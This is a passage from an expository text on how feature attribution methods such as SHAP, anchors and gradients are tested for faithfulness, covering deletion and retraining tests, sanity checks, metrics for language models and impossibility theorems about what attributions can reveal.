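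Watson and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no model, the value SHAP gives a set of features (a coalition) is its probability of sufficiency, meaning the probability that those features are enough to produce the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to that probability. The same probability is called precision in Anchors. Corrected SHAP scores in effect treat every probability below 1 as 0.

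LENS returns all the minimal sets whose probability of sufficiency reaches a threshold, together with the probability of necessity for the whole list. On a German credit dataset with a threshold of 0.9, every LENS set met the threshold, while anchors fell short on 14 of 100 inputs, roughly the 10% failure rate that their default setting permits. LENS sets also had a higher probability of sufficiency than the same number of top SHAP features, though LENS had the advantage of choosing sets by the measure used in the test.

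A network rated the film review text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. The anchor for this prediction contained six of the seven words, but LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough by itself. However, LENS replaced the other words with a marker for unknown words, while anchors replaced them with random words, so the two methods tested the prediction against different alternatives.

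LENS has to examine every subset of the features, which rules out raw images. Watson and colleagues reduced emails to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line. They think that if data can't be summarised in a few intelligible parts, post-hoc explanation is unlikely to help much anyway.

### Too many sets, and sets that are too large

Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, and an applicant meets all ten. Meeting any five guarantees approval, so there are 252 abductive explanations. Changing any six could reverse the decision, so there are 210 contrastive explanations. Each explanation is correct, but an applicant who receives one can't know about the rest.

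Abductive explanations also tend to be long. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) point out that the solver has to consider every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice. A combination such as age 22 with thirty years of employment can therefore add a feature to the explanation. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shortens the sets by accepting those that keep the prediction with high probability, but the answer then depends on a distribution again.

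A prediction can have many abductive explanations, so Yu and colleagues score each feature by the share of them that contain it. In one example, a small model adds up weights from three decision trees and predicts an income below $50,000 if the total is negative. For one person the total is −0.4073. If education and working hours stay fixed, no change to the other features can raise it above −0.0010, so those two features settle the prediction. Education and marital status form the only other abductive explanation. Education therefore scores 100%, and working hours and marital status score 50% each. LIME and SHAP both assigned some importance to the person's family relationship, which is in neither set.

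These scores do separate the two lenders. For an applicant with both advantages, income and the guarantor each score 50% with the original lender and 100% with the stricter one. Exact scores are difficult to compute because they require the whole list of explanations. Yu and colleagues approximate them by stopping the search early, and they found it faster to search for contrastive explanations and collect the abductive ones along the way.

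## Testing whether attributions match the model

A solver can prove that a set of features determines a prediction, but only if the model is simple enough to search. For a large neural network, nobody can check an attribution against the right answer, because there is no record of which features mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if we knew which features mattered, we would not need to estimate their importance.

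Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, which is the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. They delete the features with the highest scores, retrain the model without them, scramble the model's weights, or plant a feature whose role they already know.

### Deleting the highest-scoring features

If a feature mattered to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. In a deletion test, the researcher removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and runs the model after each removal. A good ranking makes the prediction fall early, so a small area under the curve of prediction against features removed is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order. The prediction should then rise early, so a large area is better.

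Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are similar measures that use a single cut instead of a curve:

- Comprehensiveness is the original prediction minus the prediction without the top features. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the original prediction minus the prediction from the top features alone. Lower is better.

These measures can disagree, as they do for the loan applicant with both advantages. The table gives the areas for three rankings under the original lender's formula, where removing a feature means setting it to 0.

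| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, guarantor, postcode | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Income, postcode, guarantor | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Postcode, income, guarantor | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The ranking in the middle row places the unused postcode above the guarantor and gets the best possible insertion score but the worst possible deletion score. Insertion only requires a sufficient feature to come first, and income is sufficient. Deletion requires both income and the guarantor to be removed early, because either one keeps the score at 1. An explanation that names only income likewise has perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of 0. The choice of test therefore also determines which sense of "essential" a researcher is using.

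Like removal methods, the tests also have the weakness that their altered inputs look like nothing in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of the original images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. No attribution method had picked those pixels, so the fall can't show that a ranking was good. Some of it must come from the strangeness of the images.

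### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with an attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
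4. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The retrained network has learned to treat the average colour as blank, so a drop in its accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, retrained networks still reached 63.53% accuracy.

Several well-known methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, were no better than random choice at finding informative pixels on all three of the study's photograph collections. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate, although it needs 15 times the computation. Two SmoothGrad variants, one that squares the estimates before averaging them and one that uses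 their variance, did far better than random choice.

These results are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because the accuracy loss is measured in a new network, not the one that produced the scores. The new network can use a near-duplicate of the feature that the old one relied on, as in the earlier example of income and salary. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sharp drop in accuracy at one level can show that the last copy of some information has been removed.

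An experiment on an artificial dataset supports retraining the model after removing features. The dataset has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

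But all 16 features in this dataset contain noise from a common source, so a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel noise in the informative ones. If the original model did this, it depended on the uninformative features, and the quick fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected that dependence. ROAR measures which features carry information that some network could use, which can differ from what the network under study used.

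The test also requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, 1,350 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a smaller version of the test, with eight methods on the small images of CIFAR-10, because ImageNet would have required too much retraining. Integrated gradients again did poorly, despite satisfying its axioms, while Grad-CAM did well.

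Grad-CAM may do well on ROAR partly because its heatmaps are coarse. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, have a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. One plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

### Scrambling the model

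In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a more modest requirement, that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness and needs no trained model.

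Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their attribution maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as randomization began.

A tiny linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has four ink pixels with value 1 and four background pixels with value 0. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its weight:

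| Weights | Ink 1 | Ink 2 | Ink 3 | Ink 4 | Each background pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Random | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The background scores 0 whatever the weights are, so both heatmaps show the shape of the ink. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.78 for the absolute scores and 0 for the signed scores. Someone who looked only at the shape could mistake the random model's heatmap for a real explanation.

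In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. The networks could do this only by memorizing, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. If a heatmap of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

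*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of these checks depends on the task and the data as well as the method. When images contained more than one object and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. Many ordinary photographs have a single prominent object, and the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 may therefore have been partly due to the images.

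Researchers still use the randomization check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between a model's heatmaps before and after randomization, and suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The check can't establish that, because a program that generated random scores, using the model's weights as its seed, would also pass. Plain gradients pass too, yet they give the loan applicant's income and guarantor scores of 0.

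### Planting a feature with a known role

The images with several objects also give researchers a good idea of what a heatmap should highlight. Researchers can train one network to name the digit in an image and another to name the shape beside it. The networks use the same images for different tasks, so their heatmaps should differ. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they did, and each heatmap highlighted the object that determined the label.

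The same idea works for shortcuts. A researcher adds a small mark to most training images of one class and trains a network on them. If adding the mark to images of another class makes the network predict the first class, the network relies on the mark, and a faithful attribution should give the mark a high score. This check is essential because the network may not have learned to use a feature, even one that perfectly predicts the label in the training data.

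Planted features are usually compact and easy to recognise, so a method that finds a mark in the corner of an image may still miss a network's reliance on texture or on a combination of faint cues. Experiments with known answers can also give less encouraging results on tabular data than these image experiments did, as Frye and colleagues' test of marginal Shapley values showed.

### When two methods disagree

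Disagreement between methods is hard to resolve without known correct attributions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) named this problem. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement, and 84% of the participants said they encountered it in their everyday work. The paper reports that methods often disagree and that practitioners often resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

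How much two methods disagree depends on the measure. Suppose they explain the same refused loan application and return these top three features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Missed payments, −0.18 | Existing debt, −0.15 |
| 2 | Existing debt, −0.12 | Missed payments, −0.10 |
| 3 | Income, −0.05 | Length of residence, +0.06 |

The lists share two of three features, with the same signs. But no feature has the same rank in both lists, so a measure that requires matching ranks gives 0. For a lender choosing principal reasons, the shared features may be enough. But if the letter gave only one reason, the two methods would give the applicant different ones.

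More recently, Rezaee and colleagues compared attribution methods on the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it wrote short biographies from lists of facts. They checked how often one method's top-scoring sentence was among another method's top two.

| Method that picks the top sentence | Method it is compared with | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | Attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers | 91% |
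| LIME | Deleting one sentence at a time | 76% |
| GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP | Input times gradient | 28% |
| Attention rollout | Deleting one sentence at a time | 12% |

The exact rates may be unreliable. A simple baseline that matched words between the facts and the biography agreed with all of these methods 100% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely some of the methods agree with each other.

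*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods produce similar results, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. This may be useful to a company that is still building its model, but it doesn't help anyone explain a model that already exists. Even when two methods agree, both can be wrong. People can also manipulate attributions, as attacks cited by Adebayo and colleagues had shown by 2018.

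### Keeping the amount of text equal

Deletion is especially awkward for text, because a sentence with missing words may be ungrammatical or mean something else. In 2024, researchers proposed a softer version for language models. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, blanks out the rest, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Let D₀ be the change when the whole input is blank and D the change when only some tokens are. Soft sufficiency is then (D₀ − D)/D₀, or 0 if that is negative. For example, if D₀ is 0.8 and D is 0.6, soft sufficiency is 0.25. Soft comprehensiveness removes the high-scoring tokens instead and divides the resulting change by D₀.

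Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this. A method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less, whether or not the method picked the right tokens. They tested a Llama model on film reviews:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value zeroing, which blanks each token's representation in turn | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
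| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, simply because they kept so many words.

Huang and Chan correct a method's scores by raising them all to the same power α, chosen so that the results average a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. For instance, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. If the target is 0.53, α is 1/2 and the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The order of the tokens stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

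They applied the corrected measures to a Llama and a Mistral model on five datasets. Random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models, as they should, but no real method clearly led. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, though the margins were sometimes tiny. For one model, it averaged 0.520, while random scores averaged 0.499, level with integrated gradients and slightly ahead of plain gradients.

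Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The correction also doesn't solve the older problem that text with blanked-out tokens is unlike natural text.

When a commercial service returns only text, researchers can't measure next-token probabilities. Rezaee and colleagues instead prompt the model with only the chosen sentences, then with those sentences removed, and compare each new answer with the original. They report how much of the original answer remains, so a low comprehensiveness score is good in their paper, contrary to the usual convention.

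### Testing chained attributions

CAGE traces a prompt's influence through the text a model has already written. Walker and Ewetz tested it by deleting whole sentences from the prompt, and compared it with five attribution methods used in the ordinary way, which counts only direct influence. In the main results, which covered four models and three datasets, CAGE had the smaller deletion area in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on the fact-retrieval and long-question datasets and 16% on arithmetic problems.

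Each comparison is between the same method with and without chaining. The results are therefore good evidence that chaining helps predict the effects of deletion, but they don't show that any of the underlying scores are accurate.

Walker and Ewetz also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of the arithmetic problems. A good attribution should spread its credit over the real sentences only. They counted a real sentence as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four real sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a share from 12.5% to 37.5% counts.

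CAGE covered more real sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%, but its coverage was still only about 15% to 64%, depending on the model and the underlying method. The answer key is also weak because it is based on the assumption that the model depended about equally on every real sentence. If the model needed one sentence far more than another, an attribution that correctly showed this would lose points.

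### SHAP inside a language model

Another kind of test compares attributions with the effects of direct interventions on a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) worked with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers call these numbers features and hope each one stands for something recognisable, such as praise or a place name.

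The language model was GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, and the autoencoder had 32,768 features. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The researchers built one linear probe and one small neural network.
2. Score the features with SHAP and other methods, using the probe as the model to explain.
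3. Increase each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measure how far this shifts its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The researchers then compared the scores with the measured shifts, looking separately at the size of each shift (importance) and at whether it favoured "wonderful" or "awful" (direction).

| Probe | Score | Correlation with importance | Correlation with direction |
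| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP, identical here to integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The importance correlations for SHAP and integrated gradients are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. None of their correlations with direction is distinguishable from zero. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other much more strongly (0.42 to 0.80), so agreement between methods was a poor guide to whether they matched the measured effects.

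This does not necessarily mean that SHAP fails in general, because the scores explain the probe, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2, and the probe may use features that GPT-2 does not use in the same way. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately to test whether the scores are informative about the language model.

The other reason is how the scores were averaged. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and an average of 0.50 in the test sentences scores +0.02 if its background average is 0.49 and −0.02 if it is 0.51. The average scores should therefore have a correlation near zero with direction.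 The probe's weights, which don't depend on the background sentences, predicted direction fairly well.

SHAP scores for single sentences avoid this averaging and were slightly better on direction. When the researchers switched off features active in a sentence, the correlations were 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity hadn't about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of those deletions. They suspect that a deletion changes many features by small amounts, each too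 small for the method to detect. The study covers one small model, one autoencoder and one task.

### Whether attributions help people

People can misunderstand a model even when the attribution they see is faithful. To test this directly, researchers can show people explanations and then ask them to predict what the model will do with new cases, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they compared anchors with LIME.

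Fel tested image attributions with people in realistic tasks and was surprised by how little they helped anyone understand the models. Heatmaps could reveal a bias in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones. This matches the worry about planted features. Heatmaps are good at showing a compact mark in the corner of an image, so success with planted marks may be weak evidence that heatmaps work in harder cases.

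Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that an explanation succeeds if the idea of the model a person takes from it holds up against further examples of the model's behaviour. They looked at a wide range of methods and found that each leaves out part of the causal story, which people may then fill in wrongly. For example, people highlight text because it is important, because it is unclear or because they disagree with it, and a reader may assume any of these reasons when software does the highlighting.

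In one example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes the software misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h. The car hits a bump at 50 km/h, leaves the road and hits a wall. A heatmap of the camera image might correctly highlight the sign, but it wouldn't show which number the software read, so a viewer could easily conclude that the software read the limit as 20 and exceeded it.

Fel makes the same complaint about heatmaps in general, that they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. He considers two explanations for the poor results with users. One is that the models don't reason like people, which he tries to change through training. The other is that heatmaps contain too little information, so he developed CRAFT, which extracts recurring visual patterns, called concepts, from a network and estimates how important each one is. Importance estimates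 in this kind of method implicitly rely on attribution methods, so they need the same tests of faithfulness.

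## What theorems say attributions cannot tell us

Experiments on faithfulness test particular methods on particular models, so a poor result doesn't rule out a better method. Two groups of researchers have studied the more general question of what a user could infer from an attribution even if it were computed perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guesswork as evidence of how a model behaves near an input. Günther and colleagues prove that a user can learn almost nothing from many kinds of explanation, including gradients and anchors, if the model could be arbitrarily complex.

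### Guessing a model's behaviour from its scores

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise their loan score. The applicant applies some rule to the attribution and answers yes or no. The rule has two success rates. One is its worst-case rate over the models considered where the right answer is yes, and the other is its worst-case rate over those where the right answer is no.

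Somebody who ignores the attribution and says yes 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time on the first group of models and 30% on the second. The two rates of a pure guess always add up to 1, so a rule has to total more than 1 to be worth using. The theorem states that no rule can do this if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, and two conditions hold:

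- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and quite differently far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline puts some weight on inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. The applicant's income is 50,000, the baseline income is 10,000, and straight lines join the points in the table.

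| Model | Score at 10,000 (baseline) | Score at 40,000 | Score at 50,000 (applicant) | Score at 60,000 | Attribution for income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Because income is the only feature, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in every row. A rule that takes only this attribution as input therefore can't distinguish the three models. If it outputs "yes, more income helps" with probability p, it is correct with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one, and these probabilities sum to 1.

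We can get any attribution s, not just 0.3, by keeping the model the same between 40,000 and 60,000 and changing it far from that range so that the baseline score is 0.5 − s. A baseline score of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0, and a baseline score of 0.7 gives −0.2. So an attribution of 0 is compatible with a model in which a raise would help this applicant a lot, and a positive attribution is compatible with a model in which a raise would hurt. If the baseline is a whole population, we raise or lower the distant part of the model until the average score is 0.5 − s.

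The argument extends to more features because SHAP and integrated gradients are linear. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, both methods score each feature as if its function were the whole model, so the other features' scores don't help to tell the three cases apart.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The gradient does distinguish these models, since it is positive for the first, zero for the second and negative for the third. But it describes a model only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input, so it would mislead the applicant if the line bent at 50,001.

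Bilodeau and colleagues also apply their results to recourse, which means finding changes that would get a person a better decision, and to checking whether a model uses a spurious feature, such as the scanner's lettering on an X-ray. When they tested attribution methods on trained models, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. These tests matter because the proof alone shows only that bad cases exist, not that ordinary training produces them.

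### Querying the model

Their alternative is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the applicant above, one run at an income of 60,000 is enough to tell the three models apart. If the question is whether any income between 50,000 and 60,000 would bring approval, the user can try many values in that range. If 1% of the range leads to approval, 300 random tries will all miss it about 5% of the time.

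Running a credit model 300 times takes very little computing. Finding a rarer outcome requires more runs, which could take a lot of computing with a large language model.

The drawback is that the user needs access to the model and a specific question to test. A rejected applicant usually has no access, and a developer looking for unknown faults doesn't have a question yet. Attribution is attractive partly because it requires neither a hypothesis nor a list of things to try. A developer could still use it to choose which features to examine, then test those by querying the model.

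### Trial criteria with "no effect"

One of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples of a doubtful inference comes from cancer research. In 2021, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues published Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses patient records to estimate what the results of a completed drug trial would have been if it had admitted different patients. *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022) reports that the records covered 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer.

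The outcome was the hazard ratio for overall survival, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, the players in the Shapley game were the trial's eligibility criteria, and a criterion's value was the average change in the hazard ratio when it was added to each combination of the others. The study treated criteria with values near zero as having "no effect", and therefore as ones a trial could drop.

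That inference is not valid in general, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did for the patient with a fever and a cough. Here is an invented trial with two criteria:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.70 |
| A only | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding criterion A first raises the hazard ratio by 0.10, and adding it after B lowers the ratio by 0.10, so A's Shapley value is 0. The same is true of B. But if the trial uses both criteria and then drops A, the hazard ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the drug looks less effective.

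The theorem itself applies less directly, because Bilodeau and colleagues state it for features that vary continuously, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The study's practical conclusion may well be right, because it doesn't depend only on the Shapley values. The researchers also simulated the trials with relaxed criteria, which amounts to querying directly. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* says the ratio rose by 0.05, but the change is small either way. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* says the study found that the hazard ratio varied little across combinations of criteria. If so, large effects that cancel,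 as in the invented trial, are unlikely here.

### Explanations that narrow down the possibilities

Günther and colleagues ask the general question of whether an explanation tells the user anything substantial about the model that the prediction hadn't already revealed.

One definition of an informative explanation starts with the class of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. After seeing the prediction, the user can discard every function that gives a different output for this input. After seeing the explanation, the user can also discard every function for which the same method would have given a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the class of functions that remains is less complex than the class that remained after the prediction alone.

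The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which records how well a class can fit random noise. It works like this:

1. Draw n inputs at random and give each one a random label, +1 or −1.
2. Find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels, where agreement is the average of label times output.
3. Repeat with new draws and take the average.

Suppose a lender approves (+1) or refuses (−1) applicants based on whether they have a high income and whether they have a guarantor, and we have seen it approve someone with both. There are three other kinds of applicant, so the lender could be using any of eight decision rules. Whatever random labels we give the three kinds, one of the eight rules matches them all, so the average agreement is 1. Now suppose we learn from an explanation that the lender approves everyone with a high income. It must then approve applicants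 with a high income and no guarantor, which leaves only four possible rules. Their agreement on that kind of applicant averages 0, because the label is random and the output is fixed. On the other two kinds it is still 1. The complexity has fallen from 1 to 2/3, so the explanation is informative.

Günther and colleagues show that faithfulness isn't enough, because an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but leaves the complexity at 1. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. A gradient of 0 from a three-level decision tree excludes only trees with a boundary exactly at the input, and the rest can fit noise just as well.

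For the small lender, a user can work out the whole lending rule from one SHAP explanation, but only because there were just eight possible rules. With the earlier reference data, where half the people have each advantage, the original lender's scores for this applicant are 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1/4, so by completeness the lender approves three-quarters of people and refuses exactly one of the other three kinds of applicant. Because the scores are equal, that must be the applicant with neither advantage.

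The table gives the main results for larger classes. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that gets a different decision, for example "you would have been approved with an income of 54,000".

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be any of these | Informative if the model must be one of these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree; linear functions with tiny, steep wiggles | Linear functions with bounded coefficients; functions whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
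| SHAP with marginal sampling | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

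For gradients, the proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around the input so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The randomly drawn inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the function still fits their labels as well as before. Restricting the class to functions that match the explanation therefore doesn't reduce its ability to fit random labels.

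SHAP is harder to dismiss in this way because it averages over distant inputs. But its scores at a given input depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that input. Hardly anyone else has an income of exactly 50,123.45 or exactly the same debts. A deep enough tree can give people who share none of a person's exact values any outputs without changing that person's SHAP scores. Counting equations also suggests that this is possible, since with ten features there are ten SHAP equations for 1,023 unknown averages, one for each non-empty set of features.

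The result for sums of trees is the clearest example of what "not informative" means. When a model adds up one function per feature, SHAP correctly scores each feature as its function's value minus that function's average. A user who sees +0.1 for income therefore knows what income contributed to this prediction. But if the function for income can be a tree of any depth, the user can't infer from that score what income would contribute for someone who earns one unit more.

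The explanations that never fail in the table are those that guarantee the model's decision across a whole region of inputs. If an anchor has no exceptions, everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every point closer to the original input gets the same decision as that input. Ordinary counterfactual software finds a nearby point with a different decision but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest, so in practice users don't get this assurance about closer points.

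### How far the results reach

Both theorems assume the model could be almost any function, but a trained model is not an arbitrary function. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, which partly answers the objection that their theorem needs a contrived model, but any average depends on which models one considers likely. If an applicant could safely assume that a loan score never falls as income rises, they could rule out the falling model in the first table, and the attribution would no longer have to cover it.

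Günther and colleagues build such assumptions into the class of functions, so their positive results are as relevant as their negative ones. Smoothness may be a realistic assumption. They cite accurate image classifiers, built by others, whose gradients change only slowly, and they note that robust networks often have gradients people can interpret. Assuming shallow trees helps less than it appears to, because many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, and a single tree that reproduced the sum could be very deep.

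The positive results are also weak, because an explanation counts as informative however little it reduces the complexity. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how large the reduction is. If a parameter β limits how fast gradients can change, β = 0 gives linear functions, where one gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. As β grows without limit, the gradient reveals nothing. Nobody knows at which value of β a gradient stops being useful.

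Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation should carry some information about inputs other than the one being explained, because every practical method examines the model at other inputs. An applicant who wants to improve the outcome, or an auditor who wants to know how the model treats similar people, needs that information. For a user who only wants to divide up a prediction's distance from the average, it is enough to explain the one decision without reconstructing the model.

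Combining explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. When single explanations are informative, many together could establish something that one can't, such as that a model uses a discriminatory feature, but Günther and colleagues leave the theory of this to future work. The results assume an honest provider and exact scores, so they don't depend on bad faith or sloppy computation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit on ranking correlated features.

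These findings are the basis for the researchers' doubts about Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that nobody can deduce anything tangible from an explanation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the person's case, and that this is surely not what the legislators intended. Their argument is mathematical, and a court might accept an accurate statement of the "main elements of the decision taken" even if it reveals nothing about other cases. Such a statement would be harder to defend as a basis for challenging the decision, because a person who alleges unequal treatment has to compare their case with somebody else's.

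### Adding guarantees to explanations

One response is to keep the explanation and add a guarantee of its stability. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as an explanation with two numbers, r and δ. The explanations at any two points within distance r of the input differ by at most δ times the distance between those points.

For example, suppose income is measured in units of 10,000 and the applicant, who earns 50,000, has a score of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1. The gradient alone does not determine the score at 60,000. If r is 1 and δ is 0.02, the gradient stays between 0.08 and 0.12 over that unit, and the score at 60,000 must lie between 0.59 and 0.61, which the applicant can act on. Günther and colleagues prove that such explanations are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, although a plain gradient is not.

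Someone still has to establish r and δ. Sampling a few neighbours would only suggest that the explanation is stable, and a proof for a large network could take a great deal of computation. The checklist from Sarpong and Commey includes a measure of stability, but a measured average is weaker than a guarantee over the whole region. There is also no reason to expect r to be large enough to matter. For example, a guarantee that covers incomes up to 50,100 is of little use to someone who hopes for a raise of 5,000.

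### Building models that people can read

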